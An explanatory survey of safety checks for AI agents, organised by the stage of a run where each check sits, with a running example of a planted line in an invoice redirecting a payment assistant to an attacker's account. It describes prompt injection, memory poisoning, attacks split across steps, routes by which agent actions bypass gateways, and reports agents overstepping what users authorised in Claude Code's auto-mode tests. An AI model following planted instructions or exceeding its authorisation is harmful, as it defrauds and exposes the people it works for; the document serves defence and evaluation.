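# Safety checks at different stages of an AI agent's run, and how the stage of detection limits the remedy

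## How an agent's run unfolds and where a check can stand

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or making a payment, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action, until it answers the user. Developers add safety checks, which inspect part of the run and can intervene when it looks unsafe. A check can run before the first action, between actions, or on the final answer. Later checks have more evidence but can prevent less. Before the first action, nothing has happened yet, so a check has little to go on. By the final answer, the record of the run is complete, but a payment may already have gone through.

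An office assistant might have access to a company's files, bank account and email. An employee asks it to pay the approved invoices in a folder and email a summary. One invoice comes from a genuine supplier, but an attacker has added a line with a new bank account and an instruction to send the payment there. Security researchers call this prompt injection, an attempt to redirect an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. The attacker can do this without a password, as long as they can get text into a document the assistant will open.

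Researchers have tested cases very close to this one. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a bank where a user asks the agent to pay a bill and planted text is meant to make it send money to an attacker. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an open-source banking assistant and hides the instruction in a note on an invoice from a vendor named Contoso. In one run, the assistant picked the attacker, "Alice", as the payee and filled in a payment method, then stopped to ask the user for confirmation because its standing instructions required it. The security company Blue41, in a case study of its own work for a European bank, describes how instructions in the description field of a transfer could reach the bank's assistant and shape what it told the customer.

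### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the first action, the software assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, the tool definitions, a description of what the agent is allowed to access, any instructions the user has saved, the current working folder and, last, the user's request. Other agents also load memory from past sessions then; the invoice assistant might load notes on each supplier.

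The model then outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it outputs a tool request, the surrounding software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes its final message to the user. Some agents write a plan first and update it as they go. Bolin points out that the final message is not the agent's only output. A coding agent's main product is the files it has changed, and the invoice assistant's is a set of payments. The assistant's summary email could be polite and accurate even if a payment it lists was a theft.

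Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, have a compact notation for all this. They write the request as *u* and the available tools as *T*. At step *t* the agent proposes an action *aₜ* and, once the action has run, receives an observation *oₜ*, which is the tool result. The history before step *t* is

*Hₜ* = {(*a₁*, *o₁*), …, (*aₜ₋₁*, *oₜ₋₁*)}

and a check on a proposed action works from (*u*, *T*, *Hₜ*, *aₜ*). The trajectory is the full record: the request, the tools and every action with its result. Loaded memory has no symbol of its own, so it is simplest to count it as part of *u*.

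Suppose the assistant lists the folder (*a₁*) and receives the file names (*o₁*), then opens the altered invoice (*a₂*) and receives its text (*o₂*), including the planted line. It then proposes a payment to the new account (*a₃*). The employee's request contains nothing suspicious by itself, but a check at this point can compare the payment with both the request and the invoice.

Evidence therefore accumulates during a run. In Codex, each new prompt contains all of the previous one and adds to it. If a long run produces more text than the model can take in, Codex replaces that text with a shorter version. A check that works from the shorter version has less evidence than one that has the full log.

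### What makes a check, and what makes a stage

A check has two parts, a detector and a rule for what happens when the detector fires. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) separates the two in DeepResearchGuard, a system for agents that search the web and write reports. At stage *k*, a classifier *fₖ* takes the current text, the context and a memory of earlier cases, and returns a category and a severity from 1 to 3. A policy *πₖ* then turns these into an action. Severity 3 stops the run; at 1 or 2, the guard edits the text and lets the run continue. The separation is useful because the parts can fail independently. For example, a detector may correctly spot a line planted in an invoice, and a crude rule may then cancel every payment in the folder.

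Commercial systems make much the same distinctions. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents, defines a control by the risk to detect, the point in the run to check for it, and the response. A control on a plain model can either label content or both label and block it, but a control on an agent can only block it. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a separate set of open rules for governing agents, has four verdicts: allow, warn, deny, and escalate.

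Some checks pause the run until they finish, and others operate while it continues. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes both kinds for checking a request. A blocking check finishes before the agent starts. A parallel check runs alongside the agent, which saves time, but the agent may have done some work before the check finishes. This matters little for a chatbot that has only written a few sentences nobody will read, but an agent whose first step is a payment may already have made it. Human approval is the slowest kind of blocking check. The software saves the state of the run, waits for a person to accept or reject the proposed action, and then resumes the same run, hours later if necessary. Monitoring tools record what an agent does without stopping anything. Their records can help an investigator or trigger an alarm, but they don't change the outcome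 unless someone acts on the alarm.

A stage is a point in the agent's run, defined by what a check can observe by then and what can still be changed. What the check can observe matters because the same action can be harmless or dangerous depending on what came before. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with permission to post on Slack, the workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary is fine, but the same permission becomes a hazard once the agent has read a confidential document. Guards for robots and other embodied agents also need context about the physical surroundings. In an example from *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a guard can recognise a candle as a danger only when the camera image shows something flammable nearby. According to the same paper, intervening earlier stops unsafe behaviour sooner but provides less concrete context than intervening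 later.

A check can judge only the actions that pass through the place where it sits. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. A gateway, a program that relays tool requests, receives each request in full detail, but code that the agent runs can bypass it by opening a network connection directly. By the paper's analysis, five of the 15 routes escape every kind of control except one inside the core of the operating system, which records that something happened but not its content. Most of this rests on reasoning about designs, since the paper's standard test exercised only four of the routes. Still, it is a good reason to read "we check every tool call" as covering only the actions that reach the check.

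### Four kinds of check

An *ingress check* examines the request and everything loaded before the agent's first action. For the invoice assistant, that means the employee's message, the tool definitions and the supplier notes. It cannot examine the invoices, because the assistant has not opened them yet. A *trajectory check* works during the run, either on a proposed action before it executes or on a tool result before the agent reads it. This is the earliest stage at which a check can detect the planted line. A *draft check* examines a proposed answer that the agent can still revise. A *final check* examines the exact answer about to be sent, which the agent can no longer revise.

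Published systems divide an agent's run differently. *S^3* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses seven stages and places a separate safety component at each step of the workflow. Huang and colleagues use four stages, and Microsoft's Foundry uses a different set of four.

| Kind of check | Xiao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Microsoft (Foundry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingress | Input; memory | Input | User input |
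| Trajectory | Planning; tool selection; tool execution; tool observation | Plan; research | Tool call; tool response |
| Draft | None | Output (reads and edits a drafted report) | None |
| Final | Output is a stage, but has no check | Output (can block the report) | Output |

Some checks do not fit neatly into one stage. A plan exists before the first tool call, but the agent wrote it, so a check on the plan belongs with the trajectory checks. At the tool-execution stage, Xiao and colleagues inspect the state of the environment, which an action may already have damaged. DeepResearchGuard's output guard fits two rows, because it receives a draft but rewrites it itself instead of returning it to the agent. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) is even harder to place. It puts its guard just before the reply, with the whole run and the evolving draft in view, partly because checking each of dozens or hundreds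 of tool calls would slow the agent down. The guard counts as a draft check if the agent gets another turn, and otherwise as a final check.

Other lists are longer. Microsoft's specification has eight points, including the agent's start-up and shutdown, and *MAS-Guard* (2026) adds the moment when a new tool registers with the agent. The number of stages is a poor guide to coverage, since the four-stage research system checks the answer and the seven-stage workflow doesn't.

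### From chat filters to agents

Checks on the request and on the answer came first, because there is little else to check in a chatbot. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA that used one filter to check messages before they reached the model and another to check replies before they reached the user. With both filters on, a system built around GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. The model blocked 93% of the harmful requests without the filters, so its own training accounted for most of the protection.

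Two months later, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) published Llama Guard, a guard model, meaning a separate model used only to judge whether text is safe. They argued that judging a user's message and judging a model's reply are different tasks, which the moderation tools of the time did not distinguish. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, so only the reply is unsafe. Llama Guard handled both tasks, with its instructions worded differently for each.

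Filters of this kind treat "safety as a property of text in isolation" (*SAFETY SENTRY*, 2026), an assumption that fails once a model can act. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. A chat filter judges the command by the words around it, but what matters is that nobody can undo the deletion. Similarly, in the invoice case, "Pay 4,000 euros to this account" is an ordinary sentence, and the harm depends on whose account it is.

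Zheng and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a later version of the model, on three sets of recorded agent runs. It judged 46.5% of the runs correctly on average, against 83.0% for their own guard, which they had trained on agent runs. On single tool calls, Llama Guard 3 found few of the unsafe calls in one test set, but it was the most accurate model in the comparison on another, TS-Bench-Harm, at 82.2%. This was probably because the harm in that set was visible in the wording. Chat filters therefore have some value for agents, but mostly where the danger is in the text.

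Developers responded by adding checks inside the agent's loop. GuardAgent (2024) turned a user's written policy into code that tests the agent's actions. Microsoft's Foundry already had input and output controls, and Microsoft later added controls on tool calls and tool responses.

### How to measure a check

Four rates recur in this literature. The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe cases that a check lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of safe cases that it flags. The *attack success rate* is the share of unsafe test cases in which the harmful outcome still happens. The *safe completion rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent achieves the legitimate goal without the harmful outcome.

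Suppose a company runs the invoice task 200 times, 100 times with a planted instruction and 100 times without, and a check reads every invoice before the assistant does. The check flags 80 of the attacked runs and 5 of the clean ones, so its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 5%. In the 20 attacked runs that the check misses, the assistant ignores the planted instruction 8 times and pays the attacker 12 times, so the attack success rate across all 100 attacked runs is 12%. In the 80 attacked runs that the check flags, the assistant never pays the attacker, but it finishes the job properly in only 50 and abandons it in 30. Those 50 runs and the 8 in which the assistant ignored the instruction and finished anyway give a safe completion rate of 58% on attacked runs, even though the check caught 80% of the attacks and 88% of the attacks failed.

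Which cases count as unsafe depends on the stage being checked. Zheng and colleagues distinguish the presence of a risk from an unsafe run, so a run that contains a planted instruction is still safe if the agent recognises it and carries on correctly. In the example, a check on invoice text should flag all 100 altered invoices, while a check on payments has nothing to flag until the assistant proposes a wrong payment. The two checks' miss rates therefore have different denominators and are not directly comparable.

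Attack success rates also depend on what is counted. Debenedetti and colleagues count an attack as successful when the attacker's goal is met, and their "utility under attack" is close to the safe completion rate. Zhou and colleagues required a completed transfer, so they counted the run in which the assistant chose Alice and then asked for confirmation as a failed attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports both a similarly strict rate and a relaxed one that includes attempts with wrong or missing details. The Alice run would probably look worse on the relaxed count. Some attacks never reach the agent. In a small banking test in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the planted text reached the agent in only four of six attacked runs, and the agent sent the money in all four. The success rate is 67% if the two undelivered attacks are included and 100% if they are excluded.

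A low attack success rate can also be weak evidence that a check works. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a test of a strict list of permitted payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 attacked cases for each of two current models. Attack success was zero both with and without the list, because both models resisted the attack unaided. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% with the list in place, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

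## Checks on the request before the agent acts

An ingress check can examine only what is in the model's prompt when the model chooses its first action. This includes invoices that the employee attaches to the message. If the assistant opens the invoices from a folder instead, they arrive as tool results and have to be examined by a trajectory check, as does a web page that the agent fetches at step five.

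Whether an ingress check can examine an agent's memory depends on how the agent loads it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw. HERMES copies its stored memories into the standing instructions when a session begins, so an ingress check can examine them. OpenClaw looks memories up with a search tool during the run, so they arrive as tool results, after the ingress check. Once a malicious entry was in memory, it influenced a later session in 65% of cases with HERMES and 17% with OpenClaw. The paper attributes the high rate for HERMES to the automatic loading.

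*MAS-Guard* has a separate check for tool descriptions, which runs when a tool registers with an agent. It is an ingress check if the tool registers before the agent's first action, and a trajectory check if the tool registers during the run.

### What the check can and cannot examine

An ingress check can compare what the user wants with the permissions the agent is about to receive. If the employee asks only for a list of unpaid invoices, the assistant doesn't need the payment tool. The check can also assess whether the request is harmful, and search the supplier notes and tool descriptions for planted instructions. It can't examine the agent's plan, files the agent hasn't opened or the effects of its actions, because these come later in the run.

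In the invoice case, the request is harmless and the planted line is in a file that the assistant has not yet opened. An ingress check could therefore catch every harmful request and the company could still lose its money. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that an input filter blocked 63.7% of hazardous inputs with no false alarms but detected none of the risks that arose later in the run.

### Remedies before anything has happened

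At this stage there is nothing to undo, so the remedies are easy to apply. The software can refuse the request, ask the user a question, remove suspicious text, give the agent fewer permissions or pass the request to a person. Among published designs, *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) can accept, reject or clean up the suspicious material. *MAS-Guard* can also send feedback to the agent or ask the user to confirm.

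Narrowing permissions is especially useful for the invoice assistant because it can work even when the attack goes undetected. Suppose that, before the run starts, the software limits the assistant to paying accounts the company already has on file. The attacker's account isn't on file, so the payment fails even though no check noticed the planted line. *MAS-Guard* supports such limits with a written charter for each agent, which lists the capabilities in and out of scope. But whoever sets a limit this early has to guess what the task will require. In the aiAuthZ test, a strict list of payees blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new.

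Checks at this stage have little evidence to act on, so they will refuse some legitimate requests. When the suspicion is weak, asking the user a question is better than refusing, because an unnecessary question takes a few seconds to answer while a wrong refusal leaves the whole task undone. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark with 153 harmless cases that closely resemble attacks. In one type of case, the user wants to check the syntax of a suspicious web address, which a guard can easily confuse with an attempt to visit it. A check on the request can use little except the wording to tell the two apart.

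Dash and colleagues measured how well four prompt-injection screeners recognised text written to plant a malicious memory. Much of their benchmark places this text alongside the user's request, where an ingress check would scan it. The best screener, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as the judge. It missed 32% of the malicious texts and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more often than malicious ones (53% versus 23%).

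PromptArmor caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as a direct command to remember something, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work. After PromptArmor was adapted to these attacks, its overall detection rate fell slightly, to 62%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. If a false statement about company policy looks exactly like a true one, more training on the wording won't separate them.

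### Blocking and parallel checks

All of these remedies assume a blocking check, one that finishes before the agent starts. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs checks in parallel with the agent by default, according to the *Guardrails* page of its documentation. A developer must set `runInParallel` to false to get a blocking check. In both modes, a detection raises an error that stops the run.

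Suppose the check takes two seconds and each of the assistant's steps takes one. The assistant lists the folder, opens the invoice and then makes a payment, so a check running in parallel finishes before the payment goes through. If the employee had typed the supplier's name and the amount into the message, the assistant could have paid in its first step, and the check would have finished a second after the payment.

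A parallel check is reasonable for an agent that begins by reading, but the parallel setting doesn't guarantee that it will read first. One compromise is to let the agent read while the check runs and require a person's approval before any payment. OpenAI recommends approvals for actions with side effects, and a blocking check when starting the agent is too risky or expensive.

The SDK's input checks run only on the user's initial input, and only for the first agent in a workflow. If that agent hands the job to a second agent that makes the payments, no input check runs on the handover. A developer who loads memories from storage would probably need to screen them separately.

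Checks can also crash. When a check crashes in a companion library from OpenAI, the run continues as though the check had found nothing, unless the developer has turned on a setting that raises an error.

### Screening memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses poisoned memories that look harmless by themselves, such as a note to "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which seems sensible but can lead an agent to prioritize a phishing email. A-MemGuard therefore compares memories with one another. It retrieves the four memories most relevant to a request and has the model reason from each one separately. It then reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, scores how far each chain departs from the rest, and drops any memory whose score passes a threshold. It saves the rejected chains in a separate store of lessons. Before acting, the agent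 compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles a past mistake, so this second part is a trajectory check.

Suppose the invoice assistant has four notes on a supplier. Three give the supplier's usual bank account, and one, planted by an attacker, gives a new account. The planted note leads to a different payment from the other three, so A-MemGuard would drop it. But if the supplier really had changed banks, the one correct note would differ from the rest, and A-MemGuard would probably drop it. Wei and colleagues assume that most memories are honest, and their results suggest that the comparison needs a fair number of memories. In one set of tests, retrieving eight memories instead of two cut the attack success rate from 42% to 4%.

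In tests with GPT-4o-mini on an agent that answers questions from health records, A-MemGuard cut attack success at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2%, consistent with the paper's main claim of a cut of over 95%. Judged by the agent's final action, the attack still succeeded in 36% of cases with one memory-retrieval method and 13% with another. The three simpler screeners in the comparison left final attack success at 98% or higher.

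Other researchers have since tested the method, with very different results. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted it to their own benchmark in *MemForm*. *MAFIA* (2026), a paper about a new attack, tests the official code. Xiao and colleagues used A-MemGuard as the memory check in their comparison of stages.

| Source | Test | Effect on attacks | Effect on safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Health records agent | Final success fell from 100% to 36% or 13% | Accuracy fell by 11.7 or 1.5 points |
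| Xiao and colleagues | Memory examples from their own benchmark | Caught 98.5% | Flagged none |
| *MAFIA* | Health records, new attack | Caught 72–81% of poisoned retrievals | Flagged 41–48% of harmless retrievals |
| Pan and colleagues | Five ways of manipulating how memories form | Average success fell from 58.8% to 50.6% | 2.4% of answers went wrong |

Part of the spread comes from what the attacker changes. Pan and colleagues include attacks in which every record is genuine, but the attacker influences which records the agent keeps or the order in which it processes them. They count only queries that the agent handles correctly both without memory and with clean memory. A-MemGuard cut attack success from 56.8% to 21.4% when the attacker changed the order, but changed it by less than five percentage points in the other four categories. In one of these, where the attacker skews the selection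 of genuine records, attack success rose by one point, probably because the remaining records agree with one another and none stands out as suspicious.

The false alarm rate in the *MAFIA* test is a more basic problem, because an agent that loses over 40% of its legitimate memories gets much less benefit from having a memory.

A low attack success rate can also hide false alarms. *SMSR* (2026) describes a simplified version of the method, which compares an answer that uses memory with one that doesn't and returns the answer without memory if they differ. Attacks succeeded in 3.8% of 450 cases. The questions were about a company's internal policies, which the model couldn't know without memory, so the check always flagged the malicious answer. It would presumably flag many correct answers for the same reason.

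*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks memories using evidence about where they came from. The check runs whenever the agent retrieves a memory, so it is an ingress check only if that happens before the first action. The system links each memory to the past actions that produced it and the files those actions touched. A trained model then predicts the risk that the memory will help an attack and the risk that it will make the legitimate task fail. To train the model, Chen and colleagues ran the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the original memory and once with a neutral rewrite, and compared the outcomes.

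With the false alarm rate fixed at 10%, ExpGuard caught 69–76% of risky memories. Claude Opus 5.5, prompted with a few examples, caught 41–49%. In a separate test across nine combinations of attack and benchmark, attacks succeeded 45–72% of the time with no defence, 11–29% with A-MemGuard and 9–27% with ExpGuard.

When few memories are risky, a false alarm rate of 10% can make most flags wrong. In one of the test settings, about 7% of memories were risky. Out of 1,000 memories there, ExpGuard would catch 47 of the 66 risky ones but also flag 93 harmless ones, so about two flags in three would be wrong. Withholding every flagged memory would therefore remove more harmless memories than risky ones. ExpGuard instead has a language model rewrite a flagged memory to remove the harmful guidance and keep the useful part, then scores the new version. It withholds the memory only if the score is still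 too high after a set number of attempts. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has learned that routine cleanup means clearing the whole workspace. A repaired version could limit the advice to temporary files.

Developers can also screen memories earlier, when the agent saves them. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that poisoned memories corrupted the agent's behaviour in 62.6% of cases with no defence and 10.7% with the best one, while accuracy on clean tasks fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%. The second- and third-best defences both acted when memories were saved. Screening at that point can still be too strict. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a filter that rejected all 23 entries it processed, which kept the attacks out but left the agent's memory empty.

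## Checks during the run

What a trajectory check can change depends on whether it runs before an action or after a tool result.

### Before an action and after a result

A check before an action can allow the action, block it or hold it for a person to approve. In the invoice case, it can stop the payment to the attacker. But the planted line stays in the agent's prompt, so the agent may try to pay the same account another way.

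A check on a tool result comes too late to stop the action that produced it. This usually matters little, because opening a file or fetching a web page rarely does harm by itself. The check can still remove text, add a warning or withhold the result, which affects every later step. If it removes the planted line, the assistant can carry on and pay the supplier's usual account.

Guard designs differ in what happens after a block. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full arguments of the proposed tool call. If it blocks the call, the run ends. A guard crash or timeout also counts as a block, whereas OpenAI's companion library lets the run continue after a crash by default. In the tests of StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues replaced a blocked call with a request to reconsider, so the agent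 could still finish the task.

### One action or the whole run so far

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to check last month's payroll total and then email a summary to the company's outside accountant. The assistant opens the payroll file, copies its contents into a new file called "summary", and emails that file to the accountant. A check that judges each action alone would probably allow all three, because the employee asked for the payroll check, copying a file is harmless, and the email looks like what the employee wanted. Together, the steps send every employee's salary outside the company. A check that uses the history can connect the attachment to the payroll file.

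Attackers can also split a harmful goal into requests and actions that each look plausible, as *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes. The paper proposes a method that works inside the agent's own model. Before each action, the method updates a representation of the whole run, which it uses to steer the model towards stopping once the harmful goal becomes apparent.

A separate check needs a rule for how much history to include. If the limit is 20 earlier steps, a check on an email at step 30 won't include the record of the agent opening the payroll file at step 1. A longer history takes more compute to process and can include the attacker's text, which might mislead the check as well as the agent.

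### Fixed rules on tool arguments

The fastest checks use no language model. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a software layer that pauses each tool call until a separate program returns a decision. The program extracts all the text from the call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database commands hidden in a query, paths to password files and phrases typical of prompt injection. It then checks the call against the company's own policies and decides whether to allow it, block it or hold it for human review. The agent waits up to five minutes for that review.

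The program looks for text nested up to 32 levels deep, because an attacker can hide a command inside layers of structured data. In the tests it found commands at depths of 9 and 20. A command at depth 50 was beyond its limit, so it treated the whole call as suspicious.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a typical call to a language model takes a second or more.

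The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues took the attacks from documented techniques, in much the same categories that the patterns cover. They acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants. The patterns also apply to only one call at a time, and the fraudulent invoice payment would probably match none of them. To stop the payment, AEGIS would need a company policy listing the permitted accounts.

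Classifiers trained on text can do worse than fixed rules at checking actions during a run. The system in *Parallax* (2026) blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions in its strictest setting. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in text caused 14 of these blocks, because it labelled ordinary file writes, emails and web requests as injections with full confidence. The default setting, which sends such actions to a language model instead, blocked none of the 50.

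### Guard models trained on partial runs

StepGuard, a small guard model with 4 billion parameters, judges a proposed action together with everything that came before it. Real unsafe runs are rare, so Zheng and colleagues generated their own. They had a language model plan and simulate a run with exactly one step where the agent first goes wrong. They kept the history up to that step and generated two safe continuations, one where the agent refuses and one where it recognises the risk and finishes the task another way. They also generated a harmless run with the same tools. The safe and unsafe continuations share a history, so the guard has to learn from the action itself.

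After initial training on 3,000 examples, the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones, so it would have blocked a lot of legitimate work. Zheng and colleagues then trained it on 4,000 more examples by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The reward for an answer was

*r* = 0.5 × [verdict correct] + 0.5 × [verdict and type of risk both correct]

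where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. They also gave more weight to whichever class the guard was judging less accurately. If accuracy on safe cases lags by a gap *g*, those cases get the weight

*w* = 1 + *λg*

With the paper's setting of *λ* = 2, a lag of ten percentage points gives safe cases about 1.2 times the normal weight. The full method also corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe cases and limits how far the weights can move. Accuracy rose to 78.4% on safe cases and fell to 86.4% on unsafe ones. Adding the balancing to the same training raised success on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 85.3% to 90.7% and attack success from 0.9% to 1.2%.

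Zheng and colleagues also tested the guard with a working agent on AgentDyn, a set of longer and more varied tasks with planted instructions, and on AgentHarm, where the user's own request is harmful. AgentHarm scores how much of the harmful task the agent carries out.

| Test | Attack success or harm score, without and with StepGuard | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
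| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |

StepGuard works well on AgentDojo, but on AgentHarm the agent completes far fewer legitimate tasks. ShieldAgent, another guard in the comparison, cut the harm score further, to 1.3, but the agent completed only 18.7% of legitimate tasks. StepGuard takes about 0.6 seconds per tool call, which is much slower than fixed rules but made up only 7% of the total time on AgentDojo tasks.

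The paper sorts StepGuard's 575 mistakes on recorded cases by cause. Of the false alarms, 44% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 26% were cases where the agent had safely handled something suspicious. Of the missed cases, 17.5% involved a risk that built up over several steps, which the guard failed to connect even though its input included the earlier ones.

### When the command does not reveal its effect

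A check can have the whole history and still lack a fact needed to judge the agent's next action. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that proposes a standard command to clean up and rebuild a project. The same command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a build file in the project.

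The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the network switched off, after saving a copy of the sandbox's state. It records which files changed, which connections the command attempted and whether the command read any passwords. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

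Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any check, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

| Evidence given to the approving model | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by the model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
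| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model still treated the safe twins as suspicious. When it observed the effects, it could distinguish the harmful cases from their safe twins.

Caper can't rehearse an action whose effect leaves the sandbox, such as a bank transfer, so it would do little for the invoice assistant. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions, which Wu and colleagues didn't test.

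### Screening tool results

Checks on actions can miss an attack that changes what the agent believes. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant controls the "tags" field in its listing and writes there that its platform rating is now 4.9. The agent accepts this and orders from that restaurant. A check on the order finds nothing wrong because the restaurant appears to be the highest-rated one.

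PIPES screens the listing before the agent reads it. It checks whether each part contains the kind of information it should, and whether that information contradicts a more trusted source. The false rating fails both checks because it appears in the tags, which should describe the restaurant's food, and because the platform's own rating field gives a lower number.

For structured results like this one, a developer writes down in advance what each field should contain and who controls it. That isn't possible for emails and web pages, which can be about anything, so PIPES checks them against the agent's earlier steps. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, a message from GitHub with a code passes, but a message from a stranger with other instructions fails. In the experiments, PIPES removed every part that failed the check and gave the agent the rest.

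The simulated attacker could rewrite one field up to ten times, and after each failure it received the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. Kariyappa and colleagues ran these attacks on AgentDyn and on VitaBench, a set of food delivery, in-store service and travel booking tasks. The table averages their results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, over the three groups of tasks in each benchmark.

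| Defence | Attack success, VitaBench | Attack success, AgentDyn | Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| Language model checks each action | 38.6% | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| PromptArmor screens results for injected text | 19.1% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| PIPES | 2.8% | 1.7% | 100% |

PIPES cut attack success from 84.7% to 2.3% across all six groups, and from 21.6% to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The check on actions did well on AgentDyn, where the attacker wants something the user never asked for, but much worse on VitaBench, where a false fact can make the wrong choice look right.

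These results probably overstate somewhat how effective PIPES is. Kariyappa and colleagues designed the VitaBench attacks themselves to target the weakness that PIPES addresses, and each AgentDyn group has only 20 cases. The researchers also had to write the field descriptions for VitaBench because its tools don't supply them, and a company would often have to do the same.

PIPES checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, so a false claim can pass if it comes from the expected source. Invoices normally contain bank details, so PIPES might accept a false account number on a supplier's invoice. It would be more likely to catch the false number if the assistant had also loaded the supplier's account number from the company's records, because the two would conflict.

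### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both kinds of trajectory check. It used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with automated checks. One scans tool results and, if something looks like prompt injection, adds a warning for the agent but leaves the text in place. The other is a classifier, a language model that judges proposed actions before they run.

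The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it checks again, reasoning in writing before it decides. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and tool results so that text planted in them can't reach the classifier. Including both also made the classifier less accurate in Anthropic's tests.

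However, the classifier often can't tell where a value came from. If the invoice assistant used this design, the classifier would receive the employee's request and a payment to some account number, but no invoice to check the number against. The evidence for approving or blocking the payment would be nearly the same whether it was genuine or fraudulent.

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its own staff, on real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on synthetic attempts to send data outside.

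| Test set | Error measured | Quick look only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The closer look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history.

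After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one extra attempt, because it receives the reason for the block and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software escalates to the user. This limit matters because false alarms add up over hundreds of steps, even at a low rate.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But their attention also faded, and the share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

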